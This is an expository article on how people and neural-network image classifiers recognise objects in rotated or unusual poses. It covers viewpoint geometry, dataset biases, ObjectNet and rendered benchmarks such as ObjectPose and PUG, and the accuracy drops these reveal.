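# Object recognition in unusual poses and viewpoints by people and neural networks

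## What rotation does to the image of an object

Object recognition means identifying an object from its image, whether a person, an animal or a computer program does it. One object can produce very different images. A coffee mug photographed from the side appears as a rectangle with a loop attached. If someone turns the mug upside down, the same shape appears inverted. If its base points at the camera, the mug appears as a disc with a short bar sticking out, because the handle is edge-on to the camera. People can usually name the mug in all these photographs, but many image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, lose much of their accuracy when a familiar object is not in its usual orientation.

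### Pose, in-plane and out-of-plane rotation

The pose of an object is its position and orientation relative to the camera, and it can be described by six numbers. Three describe translation (sideways, up or down, nearer or farther), which mostly shifts the object's image or changes its size. The other three describe rotation. Yaw turns the object about a vertical axis, like a person on a swivel chair. Pitch tips it towards or away from the camera. Roll turns it about the line of sight, like the hands of a wall clock. Viewpoint describes the same relation in terms of the camera, as the direction and distance from which the object is seen.

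Roll, or rotation about the line of sight, is an in-plane rotation. It turns the object's whole image without revealing or hiding any surface. Rotation about any other axis is out-of-plane, and it brings some surfaces into view while hiding others. A program can imitate an in-plane rotation by turning a single photograph, but a new out-of-plane view includes surfaces the photograph doesn't show. Producing that view requires another photograph, a three-dimensional model or a guess about what the hidden surfaces look like.

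"Upside down" can describe either an in-plane or an out-of-plane rotation. If the camera is level with the table, turning a mug upside down can be a pure 180-degree roll in the image plane. If the camera looks down from above, turning the mug over is an out-of-plane rotation that replaces a view of its inside with a view of its base. Rotating a whole photograph also rotates the table and shadows, unlike rotating the object alone. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), a study with rendered objects, therefore treats image rotation and object rotation as separate conditions.

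Out-of-plane rotation degrades the image of an object in two ways. The first is foreshortening. A rod of length L, tilted by an angle φ out of the image plane and seen from far enough away, appears with length L cos φ. Tilting it by 20 degrees shortens it by only 6 per cent, but tilting it from 70 to 90 degrees shrinks it from about a third of its length to a dot. The second is self-occlusion, where near parts of the object cover far ones. For example, a hammerhead shark's body may hide its hammer-shaped head when the shark is seen from behind.

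Foreshortening and hidden surfaces often occur together. Many of the hard images in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) show an object with its long axis pointing at the observer, and the paper cites 1978 work by Marr and Nishihara on this configuration. But it also describes a jellyfish and a parachute that were hard to recognize after in-plane rotation alone. Turning the image of a parachute upside down doesn't hide any of its surface or shorten it, so geometry cannot fully explain the difficulty. The rest has to do with the views that the observer is used to.

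### Canonical views, accidental views and web photographs

Mezuman and Weiss, in *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections*, list four senses of an object's "canonical view" from the psychological literature: the view that people rate best, the one they first imagine, the one they would choose for a photograph, and the one from which they name the object fastest and with the fewest errors. Palmer, Rosch and Chase suggested in 1981 that all four are the same view. For a horse, it is a side view turned slightly off-axis; their participants liked the view from above least.

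Researchers have not settled why people prefer these views. They might be the views people see most often, or the ones that show the most about an object's three-dimensional shape. Mezuman and Weiss searched for the most frequent view in hundreds of image categories and found counter-examples to both ideas. The preferred photograph of a dog is often taken from the dog's own height, although people mostly look down at dogs. The preferred view was from the side or the front in more than 60 per cent of the categories, and was the oblique view, which shows the most shape, in 20 per cent.

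Side and frontal views are often accidental, meaning that the camera's alignment hides the object's three-dimensional structure. An exact side view of a horse may show only two of its four legs, and the others appear if the photographer takes a small step. So a view can be both canonical and accidental. The extreme case is a painting seen edge-on, where only a thin strip is visible.

Freeman (1993), in *The Generic Viewpoint Assumption in a Framework for Visual Perception*, gave a way to measure how accidental a view is. When two different scenes could have produced the same image, his formula considers how quickly the image would change in each if the viewpoint, the object's pose or the light shifted slightly. If the image would change quickly, only a narrow range of positions could have produced it, so the formula gives that interpretation a lower probability. The formula also accounts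 for how well the scene reproduces the image and how probable the scene was beforehand. Applied to the strip on the wall, it favours a stick over a painting, because a stick looks like a stick from most directions. A careful observer would draw the same conclusion and be wrong, so errors on accidental views are weak evidence of how well the observer has learned what paintings look like.

Photographs on the web cover few poses, mainly because people take and choose them. Mezuman and Weiss searched Google's images for the twelve kinds of object that Palmer, Rosch and Chase had used and sorted the top results by hand. For eleven of the twelve, the most frequent view was the canonical one or its mirror image. For the horse, it was the view with the second-best rating. ImageNet, the collection of labelled web photographs on which many classifiers train, also came from search engines. The people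 who cleaned it checked that each picture contained the right object but had no instructions about the view, so the preference for certain views remained in the dataset.

Gravity and convenience also limit the poses and viewpoints that appear in photographs. *Objaverse* (2022), a large library of three-dimensional models, notes that few people would crouch on the floor behind a television to photograph it. Mugs and soap dispensers in ImageNet mostly stand on tables, according to *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017), a study of images from the iCub robot. As these objects turned in the robot's image sequences, a network trained on ImageNet failed at regular intervals, whenever the objects were not vertical. This was a qualitative observation on a few sequences. *OOWL500* (2021), a data set of objects recorded in the laboratory, adds that web pictures are also steady, which it calls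 a "professional photography" bias. Camera shake with no intended change of angle was enough to reduce recognition to between 80 and 90 per cent.

Computer rendering can produce images of an object without relying on the viewpoints photographers choose. *How useful is photo-realistic rendering for visual learning?* (2016) notes that rendered images can cover viewpoints evenly but have their own biases, and recommends adding them to real photographs rather than replacing the photographs.

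### How the models learn and how researchers score them

Most current classifiers are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers that turn the pixels of an image into one score per category. During training, a program gives the network a labelled photograph, compares the scores with the correct label, and adjusts every number slightly to raise the correct category's score. It goes through the whole collection of photographs this way many times. No step refers to the object's three-dimensional shape. If every mug in the training set stands upright, numbers that work only for upright mugs perform as well in training as numbers that would work for mugs in any position.

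Researchers then test the network on images it did not train on. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct label scores highest, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it is among the five highest-scoring labels.

A contrastive image-text model has no fixed list of categories. CLIP, the best-known example, learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. It turns each image and each text into a list of numbers, called features, and training makes the features of matching pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. SigLIP differs mainly in the formula that scores the pairs. To classify a picture, a researcher encodes the name of each category as text and picks the category whose features are closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model gets no labelled examples for the task. In *Not all Views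 are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) used it on renderings of household products, where they preferred top-5 accuracy because the product categories overlap.

A vision-language model takes an image together with text and answers in text, so a user can ask it what an object is, or which way up. (Usage varies: Michalkiewicz and colleagues count CLIP as a vision-language model too.)

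An image is out-of-distribution when it differs from a model's training data in a specified respect. A photograph of a mug from below may be ordinary in its category, lighting and background, and out-of-distribution only in viewpoint. In an example from Michalkiewicz and colleagues, a model can misclassify a mattress seen from the front as a closed laptop, plausibly because the training data contains far more closed laptops than mattresses in that view.

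More training data can make a rare view common, but it cannot restore what an accidental view hides, so the two need separating. Michalkiewicz and colleagues tried to do this using only the models' features. For each of nine models, they measured how much the features changed between neighbouring views, marked the views with the largest changes as unstable, and split those into two clusters, accidental and out-of-distribution. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between models was 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for out-of-distribution views. This is roughly what one would expect if accidental views depend on the object's shape and out-of-distribution views depend on each model's training. However, the split is rough. The models' labels matched a human annotator's judgement of accidental views 78.3 per cent of the time on average, and the researchers labelled the remaining unstable views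 "out-of-distribution" without counting which views the training sets contained.

### Invariance, equivariance and the number of poses

The set of all three-dimensional rotations forms a group, written SO(3). One rotation followed by another is also a rotation, every rotation has an inverse that undoes it, and leaving the object alone counts as a rotation by zero. The order of rotations matters, so yaw followed by pitch generally leaves a book in a different orientation from pitch followed by yaw.

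Let x be an object, R a rotation and f(x) the output of some system that looks at x. The system is invariant if the output stays the same when the object turns:

f(Rx) = f(x)

It is equivariant if the output changes in a known, corresponding way, where ρ(R) stands for the change that belongs to R:

f(Rx) = ρ(R) f(x)

When a mug turns by 40 degrees, the label "mug" should stay the same (invariance), while an arrow marking the direction of the handle should also turn by 40 degrees (equivariance). Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which ρ(R), the effect of the rotation on the output, leaves the output unchanged. For in-plane rotation, the input x can be the image itself, and engineers can build the symmetry into a network's layers. For out-of-plane rotation, x has to be the object, because rearranging the pixels of one photograph can't produce the hidden side.

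A system without such symmetry has to learn from examples, and geometry puts a floor under how many poses those examples must span. Any two orientations of a rigid object differ by a single turn about some axis, through an angle t of at most 180 degrees, and this angle serves as the distance between them. *Quaternions in molecular modeling*, a paper on describing the orientation of molecules, gives the probability density of t for a uniformly random rotation as (2/π) sin²(t/2), with t in radians. Small turns are rare under this density. Half of all random rotations exceed 132 degrees, so a test with random poses mostly shows objects very far from upright. Adding up the density from zero to t gives the fraction of all rotations that lie within t of a given one:

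(t − sin t) / π

For 30 degrees, t is π/6 and the fraction is about 0.0075. Each example pose covers at most that fraction of orientations, so covering every orientation to within 30 degrees takes at least 1/0.0075, or about 133 poses. For 10 degrees, the fraction is about 0.00028 and the minimum is about 3,550 poses. At small angles, t − sin t is close to t³/6, so halving the tolerance multiplies the minimum number of poses by roughly eight.

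Real sets need more poses than the minimum, because the regions around neighbouring poses have to overlap to leave no gaps. Larsen and Schmidt (2017), in *Improved Orientation Sampling for Indexing Diffraction Patterns of Polycrystalline Materials*, derive the same volume for crystals and note that no general formula gives the best arrangement. The table compares the minimum with actual sets from *Quaternions in molecular modeling*.

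| Tolerance | Fraction of all rotations | Minimum number of poses | An actual set, and the tolerance it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 2.5% | about 40 | 60 poses, 44.48° |
| 30° | 0.75% | about 133 | 360 poses, 27.78° |
| 20° | 0.22% | about 446 | 648 poses, 20.83° |
| 10° | 0.028% | about 3,550 | 7,416 poses, 10.07° |

The thinnest covering that mathematicians conjecture for large sets would reduce the last figure to about 5,200. Larsen and Schmidt judge a set by the greatest distance from any possible orientation to the nearest sample. They explain that the spacing between samples is a poor measure because it is zero when all the samples coincide, which is the worst possible set. A thousand web photographs of upright mugs are close to this case because they show so few of the possible orientations.

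These minimums are for one object at one distance, and covering other distances, other lighting and other mugs would raise them. Symmetry lowers them, since a plain cube looks identical in 24 orientations and needs only a twenty-fourth of the poses. In-plane rotation needs no extra photographs, because a program can turn each one through the full circle. That leaves only the direction of view to sample. The share of directions within an angle t of a given one is (1 − cos t)/2, so the minimum is 15 viewpoints for 30 degrees and 132 for 10. Only experiments can show how far a person or a network can actually generalize from one view.

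### Naming, matching and reporting a rotation

Experiments on rotated objects use three tasks. In naming, the observer sees one image and gives the object's category. Recognizing a single part, such as a mug's handle, can be enough, and the answer doesn't need to include any information about the pose. In matching, the observer decides whether two images from different viewpoints show the same object. The object may be an unfamiliar shape with no name, and the alternative may look very similar, so general knowledge of what mugs look like helps little. In reporting a rotation, the observer states the angle or axis of the object's turn. A fully invariant representation would fail at this task because it contains no information about the rotation.

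Success at one task therefore does not imply success at another. People can name a plain white ball in any orientation, for example, but cannot tell how far it has turned. Scores on different tasks are not directly comparable either, because the chance of guessing correctly varies. Guessing gets 50 per cent correct when the question is whether two pictures show the same object, but only 0.1 per cent when the answer is one of 1,000 equally likely names.

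## Photographic test sets that vary viewpoint

An ideal photographic test of pose would show the same object, such as a mug, in the same place and light, and change only how it is turned. Web photographs rarely allow this comparison, because an upside-down mug is usually also a different mug on a different surface. Researchers can either control the pose when they take the pictures or label the pose in existing pictures. ObjectNet, a widely used test set, contains photographs of ordinary people's belongings, taken in their own homes with the pose controlled.

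### How ObjectNet's photographers posed the objects

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to photograph household objects with their phones. Each request combined a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), a camera angle (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations of the object, all chosen at random. This weakens the link between an object and its usual pose and setting, which a network could otherwise use to recognize the object.

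Rotations are hard to describe in words, so the phone showed workers a rectangular box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. One animation turned the box from the object's ordinary pose to the requested one, and a second showed where to hold the camera. The box then stayed on the camera screen as a guide. For almost all categories, the workers saw no picture of the object itself, because a picture might have led them to choose an object that looked like the one shown. With these instructions, they could place objects within about 20 degrees of the requested rotation.

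The researchers began with 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 that were unsuitable, for example because people couldn't easily move them or disagreed about what they were, and 52 that too few people owned. That left 313 categories. The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 images, and the team kept 50,000. Many of the rejected images were photographs of a screen, taken by workers who didn't have the object. The checkers kept images that were merely hard to recognize, since removing them would have biased the set towards easy ones.

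ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids tuning a model on its images. Each image has a one-pixel red border, which helps people find copies that have ended up in training sets.

ObjectNet's workers were asked to photograph objects at random rotations, and its labels record the requested rotation, which may differ from the one in the photo. Some objects are harder to turn than others, so pose still correlates with category. Workers had no instructions on how to keep an object in position. Some propped it up and others held it, which put hands in the picture. They also chose where in the room to work and how much clutter to leave around the object.

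The sampling is also sparse. Four rooms, three camera angles and 50 rotations make 600 combinations, but a category averages only about 160 images. That is roughly three images per rotation, each probably showing a different object in a different home.

### The drop from ImageNet

Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained classifiers from 2012 to 2018 on the 113 categories that ObjectNet and ImageNet share. Top-1 and top-5 accuracy were both 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on the same categories in ImageNet. Because the categories match, harder categories can't explain the drop. The newer networks did better on both collections, but the gap showed no sign of closing.

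ResNet-152, a 2016 network, correctly named 29 per cent of the ObjectNet images. Its accuracy was 60 to 80 per cent on categories such as plungers, safety pins and drills, but under 5 per cent on French presses, pitchers and plates.

To find out which control mattered, the researchers ranked the conditions within each category by accuracy, then averaged the rankings across categories. The gap between the best and worst conditions was about 20 points for rotation and 15 each for background and camera angle. They also report that accuracy mostly returns to the ImageNet level if one keeps only the better conditions. In the reviews that the NeurIPS 2019 conference published with the paper, one reviewer took this as evidence against other explanations, such as lighting.

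Sorting produces a gap even when a condition has no effect, so that reading is too generous. Suppose a network is right 29 per cent of the time in every room, and a category has about 40 images per room. By a rough calculation, chance alone would put the best of the four rooms about 15 points above the worst, and the best of the three camera angles about 10 points above the worst. With three images per rotation, chance matters even more. The reported gaps therefore overstate the effect of each control, and so does the accuracy regained by keeping only the better conditions. The ranking also discards the angles, so it does not show whether an upside-down chair is harder to recognize than one on its side.

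Barbu and colleagues then made a one-time exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet. They adjusted only the last layer of ResNet-152, which turns the network's features into category scores. Eight images per category raised top-1 accuracy on the shared categories from 29 to 39 per cent, 16 raised it to 45, and 64 to 50. On eleven other data sets, earlier researchers had gained about 37 points from eight images per category. So a few examples were not enough to adapt the network to ObjectNet's conditions, at least when its other layers stayed fixed.

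People did much better in a pilot test, in which seven annotators identified the objects in a scene with about 95 per cent accuracy. The images they consistently got wrong mostly showed unusual examples of a category or degenerate viewpoints, which resemble the accidental views described earlier.

### What cropping to the object recovers

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that ImageNet photographs often show one object close up, whereas ObjectNet photographs show an object among others in a room. A classifier that outputs "table" for a photograph of a mug on a table is scored as wrong, even if it has recognized the table correctly. Top-5 accuracy allows five guesses, but in a cluttered kitchen all five may name other objects.

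Borji drew boxes around the objects in all 18,574 images of the shared categories and ran six networks on only the contents of the boxes. The fuller version of the study, *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (Borji, 2021), reports accuracy 20 to 30 points higher than the same networks achieved on whole images. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27 to 70 per cent.

The gain is smaller, at 10 to 15 points, when measured against the scores Barbu and colleagues published, because Borji's own scores on whole images were lower than theirs. He didn't have their code, and he suggests that they may have averaged predictions over several altered copies of each image, which he did not do. The larger gain is a better measure of the effect of cropping, since only the crop changed, while the smaller one measures how much of the published drop his boxes recovered.

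Cropping does not change the object's pose, so the points it recovers come from removing clutter and making the object larger in the image. On the published numbers, about 25 to 35 points of the drop remain after cropping. Borji also considers a generous case in which cropping adds 30 points to the best published results, and concludes that accuracy would still be at least 15 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

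Causes other than pose also contribute to this remainder. While drawing the boxes, Borji found wrong labels, dim rooms, hands covering the object, and objects that looked unlike others in their category. Some categories, such as bath towels and dishrags, are hard to tell apart in any pose. He also compared cropped ObjectNet images with uncropped ImageNet images, and cropping might raise the ImageNet scores too.

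The effects of clutter and pose may interact. Borji took 1,000 photographs of ten categories from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and held back 30 per cent for testing. He trained one copy of a small network on whole images, a second on the boxes around the objects, and a third on only the objects' own pixels against a dark background. They scored 67, 78 and 80 per cent respectively. The third copy was also the most robust when he rotated the images in-plane. A network may therefore recognise a rotated object on its own but fail on the same object in a crowded room.

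Detectors, which are programs that search a scene for objects, also do worse on ObjectNet. In *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, Borji (2022) tested two detectors trained on COCO on 5,875 ObjectNet images from 29 shared categories. Average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and labelling objects with few false alarms, fell from 51.2 to 23.9 for one detector and from 49.1 to 20.3 for the other. Borji attributes this partly to odd viewpoints and backgrounds but does not separate their effects. Each image had only one labelled object, so a detector could lose points for correctly finding a second one.

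### Scores since 2019

Contrastive image-text models have since scored far higher on ObjectNet than the first six classifiers. *Perception Encoder* (April 2025) introduces a family of these models, the largest of which reaches a top-1 accuracy of 88.2 per cent on the 113 categories shared with ImageNet and 79.0 per cent on all 313. The largest SigLIP 2 model reaches 88.0 and 78.1 per cent. Most published results use only the shared categories, which favours models that are good at ImageNet's list of names.

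The top model's 88.2 per cent is higher than its 85.4 per cent on ImageNet, but the ImageNet score covers 1,000 categories, many of them hard to tell apart, so the difference doesn't show that unusual poses have become easier than usual ones. A fair comparison would use the same categories and the same list of possible answers, as Barbu and colleagues did.

A model can also score higher without handling pose better. In the *Perception Encoder* experiments, random cropping, changes of brightness and colour, and left-right mirroring of the training images together added 2.4 points on ObjectNet. None of these rotates an object, although mirroring adds reversed views. Larger models also score higher. The smallest in the family reaches 71.9 per cent on the shared categories and the middle one 84.7, but the larger models also use higher-resolution images.

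Smaller models still score noticeably lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (October 2026) reports that a small CLIP model scored 64.4 per cent on ImageNet and 54.7 on ObjectNet. Further training on about 12 million image-text pairs raised the ImageNet score to between 65.3 and 66.6, depending on the training formula, but lowered the ObjectNet score to between 51.0 and 51.6. Better accuracy on typical web photographs evidently doesn't necessarily carry over to ObjectNet's conditions.

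### Turntables, walk-around videos and labelled photographs

Other test sets are less varied than ObjectNet but control more of the conditions. In a turntable set, researchers rotate each object in front of a fixed camera and choose the lighting and background. NORB, which LeCun, Huang and Bottou published in 2004, shows 50 toys in five categories, all painted one colour so that shape is the main cue. Each toy appears at 18 turntable positions and nine camera heights, under six lighting conditions. In the standard version, half the toys are for training and half for testing, and both halves cover every viewpoint. This split therefore tests whether a network can recognise the category of a new toy from familiar viewpoints. To test unfamiliar viewpoints, researchers have to remove some from the training half.

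ALOI (2005), by Geusebroek, Burghouts and Smeulders, contains 1,000 small household objects, each photographed every 5 degrees through a full rotation. It treats every object as its own category, so recognizing one from a new angle is closer to matching than to ordinary naming. Borji, Izadi and Itti's iLab-20M (2016) contains only toy vehicles, 704 of them in 15 categories. Eleven cameras on an arch photographed them at eight turntable positions, under controlled lighting and on a range of backgrounds, so researchers can vary viewpoint and background separately.

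Walk-around video applies a similar idea to full-sized objects in ordinary places. A person films a stationary object from different sides, and software works out the camera positions by matching points between frames. CO3D, which Reizenstein and colleagues released in 2021, has about 19,000 such videos in 50 categories. MVImgNet (2023), by Yu and colleagues, has about 219,000 videos in 238 categories. The object's support stays the same throughout a video, but the background changes with the viewpoint. The camera positions are relative to each video and don't indicate which side of a chair is its front, so someone has to align the videos before comparing front views across chairs.

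PASCAL3D+ (2014), by Xiang, Mottaghi and Savarese, adds pose labels to existing photographs. Annotators determined each object's pose by aligning a similar three-dimensional model with the image. The set covers 12 categories, and ImageNet3D, by Ma and colleagues (2024), extends pose labels to 200. Researchers can use these labels to count how often each pose appears and measure accuracy for each. But the photographs also differ in object and setting, so if a network does worse on cars seen from behind, the cause could be the viewpoint, the particular cars or the streets.

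Zhao and colleagues designed OOD-CV (2022) to separate such causes. Its photographs cover ten object categories, and each photograph differs from the training images in one main respect: pose, shape, texture, surroundings or weather. Researchers can compare how much accuracy the same network loses to each. The separation depends on human judgement and cannot be perfect, because an overturned car, for example, is also likely to be damaged or in an unusual place.

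Turntable and video sets almost never show undersides, because the object is resting on its base. To photograph the bottom of a mug, someone has to turn it over, hang it up or hold it, which changes its support and often its surroundings. ObjectNet's instructions to photographers call for such poses, and its images include the resulting changes.

| Test set | Objects or images | Categories | Views of each object | Range of angles | Undersides or inverted poses |
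|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 50,000 photographs | 313 | Usually one | 50 requested rotations, 3 camera angles | Yes |
| NORB | 50 toys | 5 | 162, in each lighting | Full circle in 20° steps, 9 heights | No |
| ALOI | 1,000 objects | One per object | 72 in the rotation series | Full circle in 5° steps, one height | No |
| iLab-20M | 704 toy vehicles | 15 | 88, in each setting | 8 turntable positions, 11 cameras | No |
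| CO3D | About 19,000 videos | 50 | About 80 frames | Most or all of a circle | Rarely |
| MVImgNet | About 219,000 videos | 238 | About 30 frames | Part or all of a circle | Rarely |
| PASCAL3D+ | Over 3,000 objects per category on average | 12 | Usually one | Whatever photographers chose | Rarely |
| ImageNet3D | Over 86,000 objects | 200 | Usually one | Whatever photographers chose | Rarely |
| OOD-CV | Separate web photographs | 10 | Usually one | Includes poses unlike the training set's | Not systematically |

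## Rendered tests of accuracy against rotation angle and axis

Photographic test sets show that networks do worse on unusual poses, but they rarely show how recognition changes as one object turns degree by degree. A rendering program takes a three-dimensional model of an object, its position, three rotation angles, the lights and a background, and computes the picture a camera would take, so a researcher can turn a mug by two degrees without changing any other setting. The shading still changes because different surfaces catch the light, just as it would on a real mug.

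Rendered images can look less realistic than photographs. In the simplest method, the program draws the object over a flat photograph, so an upside-down truck floats above the road. Downloaded 3D models also vary in quality, and their makers may have put little work into the undersides. A network might therefore fail because a picture looks artificial. Researchers can check for this by testing upright renderings first, although that won't reveal flaws that are visible only from below. Networks' rankings on renderings may also not hold for photographs. *PoseBench* (2026), which tests how well networks' features reveal an object's pose, found that robustness to real images varied substantially between families of networks.

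### ObjectPose

Abbas and Deny built a rendered test set called ObjectPose for *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*. They downloaded about 30 models of objects from ImageNet's categories and kept 17, mostly vehicles and furniture, plus a cannon and a hammerhead shark. They kept an object only if ResNet-50, a standard classifier, named it correctly at least 90 per cent of the time within 10 degrees of its usual upright pose.

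They turned each of 17 objects through a full circle about each of three axes, in steps of two degrees, against three backgrounds. Two backgrounds were photographs of a suitable setting, such as a road for a garbage truck, and the third was plain grey. This gave 17 × 3 × 180 × 3 = 27,540 images. The 1,683 images within 10 degrees of upright served as the baseline, and the other 25,857 showed unusual poses.

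The researchers picked the axes by hand to produce unusual poses. They didn't turn a truck about its vertical axis, for instance, because people often see trucks from all sides. ObjectPose therefore mainly tests recognition of tipped and inverted objects.

All 38 networks did worse on the unusual poses, with top-1 accuracy falling by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points (29.5 on average). Every network had scored higher on the upright renderings than on ImageNet, so artificial-looking pictures alone cannot explain the drop. But the sample was small and favourable, with 17 objects that ResNet-50 finds easy, so the exact figures could differ for other objects.

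Accuracy was lowest when the object had turned about 90 degrees out of the image plane, not when it was upside down. Foreshortening is a likely reason. A long object seen from the side can point straight at the camera after a 90-degree turn, but it shows its full length again at 180 degrees.

In a separate condition, Abbas and Deny rotated the objects in-plane and kept the background upright. Most networks did only slightly better than on out-of-plane rotations. In-plane rotation doesn't hide any of the visible surfaces, so the networks evidently depended on the orientation of familiar shapes.

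### Training-set size and what changed with it

The networks' training sets ranged from about a million images to 3.6 billion. Networks trained only on the standard ImageNet collection, which has about 1.2 million images, generally did worst. Those first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version with 14 million images, did better. The network with the smallest drop in accuracy, 14.5 points, was trained on 300 million images using Noisy Student, a method in which one network labels images for another to learn from.

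However, more images did not always help. The SWAG networks, which learned to predict hashtags from 3.6 billion Instagram photographs, did not beat the best Noisy Student network even though they had twelve times as many images. CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, also fell below the trend, but it was the only one of these models not trained further on ImageNet's categories.

Two other differences could explain part of Noisy Student's lead. Its training randomly rotated and sheared the images, whereas SWAG's only cropped and mirrored them. Network size also mattered, since a smaller Noisy Student network, with 66 million parameters instead of 480 million, learned from the same 300 million images but did no better than many networks trained on 14 million. ObjectPose therefore shows that large networks with large training sets tend to do well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of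 the number of images.

Category descriptions that mentioned an unusual pose, such as "upside-down", slightly raised CLIP's accuracy on rotated objects but lowered it on upright ones.

### Backgrounds and real videos

Abbas and Deny also compared turning only the object with turning the whole picture. Most of the weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright, but the best ones, including Noisy Student and SWAG, did better when it turned with the object.

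Abbas and Deny think the weaker networks relied on the upright background for clues, while the mismatch between object and background hurt the stronger ones. Two further tests support this. Replacing the background with grey lowered accuracy for most networks but raised it for the best. Rotating the background behind an upright object hurt the weaker networks but didn't affect the best. Noisy Student may have done well on whole-picture rotations because it was trained on rotated images, but SWAG showed the same pattern without such training.

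A test of whether the results held for real objects used about 10,000 frames from CO3D's walk-around videos, covering ten categories. The networks' accuracy was on average 5.2 percentage points lower on these frames than on photographs of the same categories in ImageNetV2, a newer set of ordinary web photographs. Four networks, including two versions of CLIP, did almost equally well on both sets.

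The smaller drop does not show that rendering exaggerates the problem, because walk-around videos contain few of the tipped and inverted poses that make up most of ObjectPose. The two photographic sets also show different objects, which may account for some of the 5.2 points.

### Multiplying the effects of rotation and size

Objects in real scenes can be both rotated and far away. Abbas and Deny first rotated objects about all three axes at once, on a grey background, and accuracy was 6 to 16.5 points lower than with rotation about one axis. When they also made the rotated objects smaller, accuracy fell to between 24.5 and 78.2 points below the upright baseline, and the best network scored 75 per cent.

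A simple formula predicted most networks' accuracy well:

P(correct when rotated and small) = P(correct when rotated) × P(correct when small)

Suppose a network correctly names 80 per cent of rotated objects and 70 per cent of small ones (these numbers are invented). The formula predicts that it will correctly name 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 per cent of objects that are both rotated and small.

The multiplication assumes that the two kinds of failure are independent. If every object the network missed when rotated was also one it missed when small, accuracy on the combination could be as high as 70 per cent. If the two sets of failures didn't overlap at all, it would be 50 per cent, or lower if rotation and small size made each other's effects worse. The formula also counts errors on upright, full-sized objects twice, although ObjectPose has few such errors.

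If the formula holds for other changes, a network that is right 80 per cent of the time under each of five independent changes would be right only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵) when all five occur together. This is an extrapolation, because Abbas and Deny tested only rotation and size.

### More objects and more realistic scenes

*PUG* (2023), from Meta's research group FAIR, uses Unreal Engine to address the realism problem. Game studios use this software to render detailed scenes. PUG's ImageNet test set has 88,328 images of 724 objects in 151 categories. The researchers changed one property at a time, such as the object's rotation, its size or the background. The table shows top-1 accuracy, in per cent, for some of the networks.

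| Network | Training images | Object yaw | Object pitch | Object roll | Camera roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 38.0 | 23.6 | 22.9 | 26.9 |
| Swin | 1.2 million | 56.9 | 35.3 | 34.2 | 41.8 |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | 47.5 | 28.8 | 28.5 | 37.4 |
| BiT | 300 million | 42.1 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 26.0 |
| CLIP, smaller network | 400 million | 41.6 | 23.8 | 20.9 | 22.1 |
| CLIP, smaller network | 2 billion | 43.8 | 24.8 | 21.8 | 24.1 |
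| CLIP, larger network | 400 million | 51.8 | 29.0 | 26.4 | 35.7 |

Every network did best when the object turned about its vertical axis (yaw). One of the six yaw angles is the unrotated pose, which gives the yaw images a small advantage but doesn't explain the whole difference. Even if ResNet-50 had named every unrotated object correctly, its average accuracy at the other five yaw angles would still be about 26 per cent, assuming equal numbers of images per angle.

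Rolling the camera rotates the whole picture in-plane. In *PUG*, eight of the eleven networks were more accurate under camera roll than under object pitch or object roll at the same set of angles. This agrees with ObjectPose, where in-plane rotation was usually a little easier.

The two smaller CLIP networks share a design, so comparing them comes closest here to a direct test of training-set size. Training on five times as many images raised accuracy by 2.2 points for yaw and about one point for pitch and roll, less than the 3.7 points gained on ImageNet. The larger CLIP network, trained on the original 400 million images, gained between 5 and 10 points. BiT was barely more accurate than ResNet-50, although it trained on 300 million images from the same collection as Noisy Student's. Swin, the most accurate of the eleven networks, trained only on ImageNet.

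However, these scores have no upright baseline, and the quality of the models varies a lot. A low score could mean that a network has trouble with rotation or with the renderings in general, so comparing axes is safer than comparing networks.

Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, rendered more than 7 million images of 2,700 objects in 54 categories. They taught 11 pretrained networks the 54 categories using images of each object in its standard pose, size, position, lighting and background. Then they tested the networks on new objects, changing one of these five properties at a time.

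Changing an object's pose reduced accuracy the most in every network. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained only a new final layer, a method called linear probing, accuracy fell by an average of 42 points for pose, 26 for background, 23 for size, 6 for position and 2 for lighting colour. They suggest that these drops differ because standard data augmentation can imitate a shift or a change of colour but not a new view of the object.

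When they retrained all the layers instead, the drop in accuracy on changed poses grew to 50 points. They describe this as a loss of robustness, but accuracy on the standard views also rose, from 72 to 83 per cent. Subtracting the drops gives about 30 per cent on changed poses with linear probing and 33 per cent with full retraining, so the networks had not become worse at recognizing objects in unusual poses.

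Four network designs each had two versions, one trained on ImageNet and one on ImageNet-21k, which has 14 million images. Averaged over the four designs, training on ImageNet-21k reduced the pose drop by only about 3 points with either method. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that more data substantially improves robustness. This is a fair summary of all five properties together, but it overstates the gain for pose.

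Showing unusual poses during training helped, but a large gap remained even when half the images of each object departed from the standard pose. The benefit did not carry over to categories shown only in the standard pose. When only half the categories varied in pose during training, the gap between them and the others averaged 60 points. Changes in position, which had barely reduced accuracy before, now produced a gap of 46 points. A plausible explanation is that the networks learned to assign objects in unusual positions to the categories that had appeared that way during training.

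### Newer image models

The classifiers in these studies date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores do not show how well current models name rotated objects. Several tests from 2025 and 2026 evaluate newer models' features, but on other tasks.

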